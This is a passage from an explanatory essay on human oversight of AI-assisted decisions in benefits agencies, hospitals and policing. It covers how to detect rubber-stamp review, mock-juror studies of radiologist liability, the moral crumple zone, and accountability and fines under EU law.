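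The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. Neither the warning nor the presence of an experienced professional prevented this.

The professionals often went against the AI, however. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. An earlier account, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by always following either system. An inspector who looked only for rubber-stamping would have found no problem, although the discriminatory AI was still influencing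 the professionals' choices.

The researchers then held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals "often" put company interests first when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness, but 13 volunteers are too few to show how often this happens. The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

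The experiment contained the same conflict, because it paid the professionals for picking high performers and the generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one on the researchers' data (about 91 per cent accuracy against 85). Overseers paid this way have a financial reason to go along with discrimination. An employer creates a similar conflict when it sets targets for speed or profit and adds a sentence about fairness.

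### Why an override rate proves little

The number of times reviewers override a system is poor evidence of oversight, because it doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Organisations are tempted to rely on it because overrides are usually easy to count. Data protection authorities have encouraged this by warning that reviewers who routinely agree with a system may not be meaningfully involved.

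In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 50 wrong. A careful overseer has a detection rate (H) of 60 per cent and a false-override rate (F) of 0.5 per cent. Her colleague doesn't read the files and overrides the AI in 3.5 per cent of cases, chosen at random.

| | Careful overseer | Random overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | About 2 |
| Correct outputs spoiled, out of 950 | About 5 | About 33 |
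| Total overrides | About 35 | 35 |
| Cases wrong after review | About 25 | About 82 |

Both override about 3.5 per cent of cases. The careful overseer halves the number of wrong decisions, while her colleague adds more than 30.

In general, if the AI's error rate is e, the override rate is

R = eH + (1 − e)F.

The override rate (R) alone is not enough to work out both the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override (H) and the share of correct outputs they override (F). If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and reviewers override 3.5 per cent of all outputs, H could be anything from zero to 70 per cent.

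A very low override rate is more informative if the agency knows how often the AI is wrong. The share of errors that overseers catch (H) can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate (R/e), because each error caught requires an override. If staff override 0.5 per cent of outputs and 5 per cent are wrong, they catch at most one error in ten. A low override rate can therefore prove that oversight is failing, but a high one doesn't prove that it works. The Polish figure can't show whether oversight was failing without an estimate of how many profiles were wrong.

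Setting a minimum number of overrides would make matters worse. Staff without time to find real errors could meet the target by overriding the system in a few random cases, or in cases where the claimant was unlikely to complain.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

The most direct way to detect whether oversight has become a formality is to insert known errors into the cases and see whether reviewers catch them. People look harder when they know they are being tested, so an agency that suspects nominal oversight should keep the usual caseload and targets during the test, as far as it safely can.

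In a blind second review, another caseworker decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The sample has to include cases in which the first caseworker accepted the output, because those contain the missed errors. In the example above, each overseer accepts about 965 outputs, of which about 2 per cent are wrong for the careful overseer and 5 per cent for the random one. If the agency reviews 500 accepted cases from each, it should find about 10 errors in the careful overseer's sample and 25 in the random overseer's. The second caseworker will make mistakes too, so the agency needs someone with more time and information to settle the disagreements.

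The time spent on each case is easier to collect, since most systems already log it. A very short time is strong evidence of nominal oversight, but a long time is much weaker evidence of real review, because a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. Averages can also mislead. If an agency expects an average of five minutes per file, a caseworker can meet it by spending 15 minutes on one file in three and no time on the others. The agency should therefore look at the share of cases that took less time than anyone would need to read the file.

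Appeals can reveal errors that everyone inside the organisation missed, but only if people appeal. US health insurers refused more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of the refusals, according to federal data reported by PBS. At that rate, 1,000 wrong refusals would lead to two appeals. Cigna expected 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal, which would still leave 95 per cent of any errors undiscovered. Appeals also reveal almost nothing about mistakes in the claimant's favour, because nobody appeals against a benefit they shouldn't have received.

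Who hears the appeal also matters, because an organisation that counts only its internal appeals can record a wrong refusal as correct. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a PxDx refusal for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

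| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | That staff miss most errors, if the rate is far below the AI's error rate | Good and random overrides count the same |
| Seeded errors | Both H and F | Staff may try harder if they recognise the test |
| Blind second review | Errors in real cases that staff accepted | The second reviewer can be wrong as well |
| Time per case | That nobody can have read the file | A long time doesn't prove attention |
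| Reversals on appeal | Errors that harmed someone who complained | Most people don't complain |

An agency with a small budget could begin by checking its time logs and running a blind review of a few hundred cases in which staff accepted the AI's recommendation. If many approvals took only a few seconds, oversight has become a formality, and the agency can spend its money on fixing how reviews are done.

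### What institutions can change

The agency should start by limiting caseloads, and it could set the limit by giving caseworkers seeded cases with different amounts of time and seeing where their detection rate stops improving. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, a caseworker can review 30 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, not 90. The agency then has to hire more staff, flag fewer claims or admit that it isn't reviewing all of them. It should also keep paying claimants while they wait, so that the limit doesn't hurt the people it is meant to protect.

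Overseers also need protected authority to refuse. An override should take about as much effort as an acceptance, should not need a manager's signature and should not count against a caseworker's targets. Caseworkers should also be able to send back files that lack the information they need. The Joint Research Centre's interviewees were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, so it would help if employers stated plainly in those guidelines when they want overseers to override. Overseers' authority has to extend beyond single cases, or warnings like Colleen Taylor's about Robodebt will again have no effect.

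The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has written the most practical guidance on these conditions. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), offers tools to organisations and their data protection officers, drawing on research, court decisions and its staff's experience of automated decisions. The final version followed in July 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, says assessors should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out. The authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) notes that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the decision. *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice published by Digital Government, stresses that the intervention must not be merely symbolic.

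The guidance can help a caseworker argue for more time, but her employer would still judge whether she had enough. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has asked for something easier to check from the Dutch tax administration, which ran the childcare-benefits model. In a letter, it takes the position that, without a specific law, the administration may use automated risk selection only under certain conditions. The administration must investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand, then check periodically whether discrimination still occurs. Those checks could uncover a problem even if caseworkers had signed every file.

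An audit is more convincing if the programme's managers don't run it. Outside auditors should choose the cases, see the raw logs and report to someone who can suspend the system. Otherwise an agency could show them only its best team, or give that team a lighter caseload during the audit.

Auditors can fail as well, so Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust". He borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because it doesn't rely on trusting its rulers. It has elections, courts and separate powers in case they are incompetent or corrupt. Laux thinks AI oversight should have similar safeguards in case anyone involved, from the caseworker to the auditor, lacks the skill to do the job or has a reason to do it badly.

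He derives six principles from this, which a benefits agency could apply roughly as follows:

| Principle | Possible use in a benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Justification | Show that caseworkers can catch the model's errors before it goes live |
| Periodical mandates | Change the auditors every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide the most serious cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | Let one body check another's work, with no single body in control |
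| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants challenge a decision and the oversight behind it |
| Transparency | Publish detection rates and audit findings |

Laux acknowledges that some of these measures conflict. Rotating auditors helps because an auditor who depends on repeat business may avoid upsetting the client, but each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. People in a group can catch one another's mistakes, but they can also talk one another into a worse decision. Laux also thinks two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgements, and suggests that the AI Act's rule of two reviewers for biometric matches would need a third if its purpose is to make oversight more competent.

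Laux's proposal is a theory of how to design institutions, and he calls for tests of how incentives affect overseers. An agency could run one fairly cheaply by no longer counting cleared files for half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many seeded errors each half catches over the next three months.

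## Who answers when an overseer misses an error?

Scan-reading software wrongly reports "no bleed" for a patient with stroke symptoms. The radiologist on duty agrees and signs the report, so another doctor gives the patient a drug that dissolves clots. The drug makes the bleeding worse, and the patient survives with brain damage.

The family may want an explanation, and they may want someone to decide whether the radiologist should keep doing this work. They will need money for the patient's care, and they may want the authorities to penalise any organisation that broke the rules. People call all of this accountability, but different bodies handle each part and apply different tests.

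### One missed bleed, four kinds of accountability

This table follows the missed bleed under EU rules, as they will stand once the AI Act's high-risk duties start.

| | Radiologist (overseer) | Hospital (deployer) | Software company (provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | What she looked at and why she agreed | What happened, and why it thought this way of working was safe | Whether it knew that the software misses bleeds like this one |
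| Professional discipline | Her employer may retrain, restrict or dismiss her, and the medical regulator may act on her licence | Managers may face internal discipline | Usually none, since software engineers rarely need a licence |
| Compensation | Liable if she was negligent, though her employer or an insurer usually pays | Liable for its staff's negligence and for its own failures | Liable if the software was defective |
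| Regulatory penalty | None under the AI Act if she is an employee | A fine if it did not assign a competent, supported overseer | A fine if it did not design the software for effective oversight |

Different bodies can reach different results. The medical regulator might let the radiologist keep working, because one mistake doesn't make her unfit to practise, while a court orders the hospital to pay for it. An authority could fine the hospital for assigning an untrained radiologist even if she had caught the bleed. If the bleed was barely visible and she read the scan carefully, perhaps nobody was negligent, and the family may get only an explanation.

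The four kinds of accountability can also conflict. A radiologist who may lose her job has a reason to say as little as possible, so the threat of discipline can keep the family from getting an explanation and the hospital from learning from the error. Air accident investigators reduce this problem by keeping safety investigations separate from proceedings that assign blame.

### The moral crumple zone

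When a radiologist misses an AI system's error, she is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the report and the people who designed the software and planned the night shift were not there.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

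One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and a misleading reading made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The press at first blamed human error, but it later emerged that managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockage that started the accident.

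Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. News reports focused on their mistake, but Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing and had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

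Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press reported the story only after months of inquiries.

The argument rests on a few famous accidents, so it shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. Elish also writes about public perceptions, mainly in the US, rather than legal liability. This matters because the person nearest the failure often doesn't pay the compensation. Detroit, for example, paid Robert Williams after his wrongful arrest. Senior officials can also be held responsible, as with Robodebt, where two former heads of department were among those found to have breached the code of conduct. An overseer is more likely to become a crumple zone through discipline or loss of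 reputation than by paying compensation.

### The case for personal responsibility

A hospital usually doesn't know whether a radiologist really looked at a scan. If she faced no consequences for skipping one, the hospital would have to rely on her conscience and occasional tests. Personal responsibility gives her a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. It also makes her more likely to object to bad working conditions, such as a list of 200 scans, because she may have to answer for every signature.

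Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

Punishing overseers makes sense for errors that more care would have prevented. If former Cigna employees' account is right, doctors there knew they were signing batches of refusals without opening the files, and it seems fair to hold them responsible. But the threat of punishment can't help a caseworker find a mistake in a score when her agency hides the reasons for the score. It may only lead her to conceal errors she discovers later.

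### When blame is fair

Blaming an overseer is fair only if a careful person in the same post would have stopped the error. That person would need the relevant evidence, the ability to recognise the error in it, enough time to look, and the power to act on what they found. If any of these is missing, even a careful overseer would let the error through, and punishing the overseer won't prevent the next one.

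| Condition | Question about the missed bleed | Who should answer if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Had she shown that she could recognise the bleeds this software misses? | The hospital, for assigning her |
| Information | Did she have the original scan, and did she know about this weakness? | The hospital, or the provider if it kept the weakness quiet |
| Time | Could a careful radiologist have read the scan in the time available? | The managers who planned the shift |
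| Authority | Could she reject the result without permission or a penalty? | The hospital, or the provider if the software had no override |

These overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. Time has its own row because employers control it directly and can measure it.

An overseer may also be to blame for lacking what she needed to catch an error, such as training or time. A radiologist who skipped the training her hospital offered can't fairly use her lack of training as a defence. If she signs a statement that she has reviewed a scan when she hasn't, she is responsible for the false statement even if her employer gave her too little time. A caseworker whose managers ignored her warning that five minutes was too short has a stronger defence than one who said nothing.

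Even when all four conditions hold, one missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose a hospital group has 90 careful overseers, who miss 10 per cent of the AI's errors, and ten careless ones, who miss 60 per cent. If each overseer meets ten errors, the careful ones miss 90 in total and the careless ones 60, so 60 per cent of the missed errors come from careful people. A manager who disciplined someone after every miss would usually punish a careful person, so she should look at how the overseer worked on that case and at the overseer's results over many cases.

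### What mock jurors punish

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge radiologists who use AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and the other against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

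The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version left out AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. These are results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
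| The AI missed it too, and participants learned what share of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist therefore fared worst when she had overridden a correct alarm. When she had accepted a wrong all-clear, as in the night-shift case, half the participants sided with the patient. That is six points lower than without AI, but with roughly 260 people in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The 25-point difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI is far too large to put down to chance.

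This creates an incentive to follow alarms, even bad ones. Suppose the software raises 100 alarms, of which 20 are real bleeds. A radiologist using her own judgement dismisses 60 of the 80 false alarms but also one real bleed. If an untreated bleed does 20 times as much harm as unnecessary treatment, her judgement prevents three times as much harm as it causes. But the safest choice for her is to dismiss nothing, because she gets no credit for the 60 patients she spares, while the one she misses may sue, and a jury is likely to take the patient's side.

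Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, describes this incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, which everyone pays for.

The incentive does less damage when the software reports "no bleed". A radiologist who wrongly rejects that report has ordered an unnecessary check, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. If she accepts the report and it is wrong, she still has about an even chance of losing in court. So she has a legal reason to look for bleeds the software missed, but very little legal reason to reject its false alarms.

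Hindsight makes her position worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, even lay jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on the stored images. If she dismissed a correct alarm, a lawyer could later find it there, marking the abnormality she missed.

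A hospital may be able to reduce the penalty by having radiologists read each scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 74.7 per cent (106 of 142) when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9 per cent (74 of 140) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

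That supports having radiologists record their own judgement first, which may also reduce overreliance. But the participants were judging how careful the radiologist seemed, and reading twice didn't help this patient. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as it did on the night shift.

Both experiments used short written cases, with no opposing experts and no discussion among jurors. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, but the results can still influence those settlements because each side's offer depends on what it expects a jury to do.

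### Would expert judges be fairer?

In Germany, courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides a malpractice case. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such experts would judge differently from jurors. It repeated a US experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

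All participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
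| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the same dose higher on average when the AI had recommended it, although two of the six differences were not statistically significant. Replacing jurors with doctors therefore doesn't remove the advantage of agreeing with the AI. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they rated a nonstandard dose about three-quarters of a point lower if the AI had advised against it.

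All the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so even the doctor who went against both the AI and standard care seemed fairly reasonable to most people. The experiment used one cancer case and physicians from university hospitals, who may judge differently from experienced court experts. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not deter doctors from using AI. Their conclusion is more reassuring for hospitals that want staff to follow AI than for anyone who relies on those staff to disagree with it.

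### Who pays in each profession

An injured patient, a wrongly arrested man and a family without benefits face different defendants and different obstacles.

| | Clinicians | Police | Public officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays | The hospital or an insurer | The force or city, often even when the claim is against the officer | The state or agency |
| Personal liability | Negligence, usually with insurance or an employer's cover | In the US, breach of constitutional rights, subject to qualified immunity | Rare; in Germany, the state can recover the money only for intent or gross negligence |
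| Discipline | Employer and licensing body | Internal misconduct procedures; some places can also bar an officer from policing | Internal discipline, usually with no licence at stake |
| Main obstacle for the injured person | Proving that a competent clinician would have caught the error and that catching it would have prevented the harm | Immunity, and proving fault by the city itself | A successful appeal may restore the payment without compensating for the harm in between |

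Missed diagnoses are already the main reason patients sue radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 cases, in which 71.3 per cent of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6 per cent in other specialties. Payments in recent radiology cases averaged $344,197. A hospital generally answers for the negligence of the doctors it employs, but many US radiologists belong to independent groups with their own insurance, and the hospital may argue that it isn't responsible for them.

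Under qualified immunity, a US officer doesn't have to pay damages for violating someone's constitutional rights unless earlier cases had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. Claims about new technology are difficult because there are few earlier cases. Even the Kentucky ruling against arrests based only on an AI match came from a single trial judge, and such rulings usually don't settle the law for other officers, though an appeals court decision would do much more to settle it.

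Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but they aren't automatically liable for their officers' actions. The claimant must show that the city's policy or custom caused the violation, or that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. A city that ignored several false matches would have a weak defence, but one that had sent everybody on an ineffective half-day course might still persuade a court that it wasn't indifferent. In England, the chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful conduct on duty, so the claimant doesn't have to prove a separate failure of training.

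A family that loses its benefits because an AI system wrongly flagged it may have the hardest time getting full compensation. An appeal can restore the payments, but proving that the decision was wrong is usually not enough to recover the cost of an eviction. The caseworker who missed the error is unlikely to pay anything herself.

### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act's fines apply to organisations, or to people who run a system on their own account. Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches its Article 26 duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that doesn't meet Article 14 faces the same ceiling. The ceiling for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

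For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The July 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, extends this rule to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. A clinic chain in that group with a turnover of €100 million could previously have been fined €15 million for assigning an incompetent overseer, but the maximum is now €3 million. Authorities cannot impose these fines until the duties apply.

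Member states decide how far their authorities may fine public bodies. If a country exempts them, its police forces, benefits agencies and public hospitals could breach Article 26 of the AI Act without risking a fine, while a private hospital could be fined millions for the same breach. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine the EU's own institutions under Article 100.

A reasonable argument for the exemption is that fining a benefits agency moves public money from one account to another and may leave less for caseworkers. But a country that adopts the exemption needs another penalty that managers will notice. Article 99 also allows warnings and non-monetary measures. An order to stop using the fraud model until caseworkers pass a proper test would probably help claimants more than a fine.

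### Suing after an AI error in the EU

The AI Act doesn't create a right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue for harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that no successor is planned.

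The proposal would probably have done little for the night-shift patient anyway. Its recitals excluded cases where the AI only advised a person who then made the harmful decision, on the grounds that the cause is no harder to trace in those cases than when no AI is involved. It could have done more for a family whose payments a model had stopped automatically.

A claim against the hospital or the radiologist therefore depends on national law. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that the patient must generally prove that the radiologist was at fault, that the patient suffered harm, and that the fault caused the harm.

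The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives the patient a separate claim against the software company. It expressly treats software as a product, and the patient has to prove a defect but not negligence. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or its link to the injury if either is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital.

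One missed bleed doesn't prove that the software was defective. If the company stated truthfully that its product misses five bleeds in every 1,000 scans and told hospitals to have a radiologist read every image, it can argue that the product was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. The patient's claim is stronger if the software missed far more bleeds than the company stated, or if the company knew about a weakness and didn't disclose it.

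This directive will usually do little for someone wrongly arrested or a family that loses benefits. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A patient's lawyer has to check when the product reached the market and whether the country has passed its law. If the country is late, the patient generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, and the older national rules still apply.

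Radiologists disagree about who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What a certificate should change

If a certified overseer misses an error, courts could treat her certificate as a defense, because she has proved that she is competent, or as a reason to expect more of her than of an uncertified colleague.

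It would be a mistake to let certification protect overseers or their employers from liability. A certificate shows that on the day of the test a radiologist could recognise bleeds the AI had missed, but she may not have looked at the scan on the night of the error. Hospitals would also have a reason to buy certificates for legal protection and then stop checking how their staff worked.

Raising the standard of care for every certificate holder would discourage sensible people from getting certified, because it would make them easier to sue. In negligence cases, English courts already judge doctors mainly by the post they fill, and a newcomer can't rely on inexperience as a defence. An uncertified radiologist should therefore owe patients the same care as a certified one in the same post.

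A certificate is better used as evidence on a specific point. If a radiologist's certificate covers missed bleeds in version 4 of the software, a court can reasonably conclude that she knew about that weakness, but it shouldn't assume that she knew about weaknesses in version 5 or about false alarms. If the certificate records a detection rate of 90 per cent, the court should also bear in mind that even a good overseer misses one error in ten. Telling mock jurors the AI's error rate made them more lenient. Telling them the radiologist's error rate might have a similar effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

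A current certificate should help the hospital show that it chose a competent person. It does not show whether she had enough time or support, which is a separate part of the deployer's duty under Article 26(2).

Elish points out that, under its certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the software has still met its standard, and the failure appears to be the pilot's alone. The same could happen in a hospital with certified software and a certified radiologist, because neither certificate covers how well they work together on a busy night.

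### Records an institution should keep

An institution that wants to show it met its own duty needs records made before the error. A policy written afterwards, or a list of training sessions without results, is weak evidence.

| What it has to show | Useful records |
|---|---|
| The overseer was competent | Detection and false-override rates, the software version and errors tested, and the date |
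| She had the necessary information | What the screen displayed, the provider's instructions, and any warnings the hospital had passed on |
| She had enough time | Caseload and staffing on that shift, and evidence of how long a proper review takes |
| She had authority | The override procedure, and evidence that managers did not penalise people for using it |
| The institution dealt with known problems | Staff warnings and incident reports, with the name of the person who replied and what they did |

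The case log should show the AI's output, the overseer's decision and, where the hospital uses a double reading, the overseer's judgement before seeing the output. If an institution requires written reasons for overrides, it should also ask for them in a random sample of acceptances.

The AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but an injured patient may have years to sue. Under the new Product Liability Directive, the patient normally has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital that deletes all its records after six months may destroy evidence that would clear its radiologist, or that the patient's family needs to show the radiologist never had time to read the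 scan. The hospital should keep the records that matter in a claim for longer, within the limits of data-protection law, and stop deletion as soon as it learns of a serious error.
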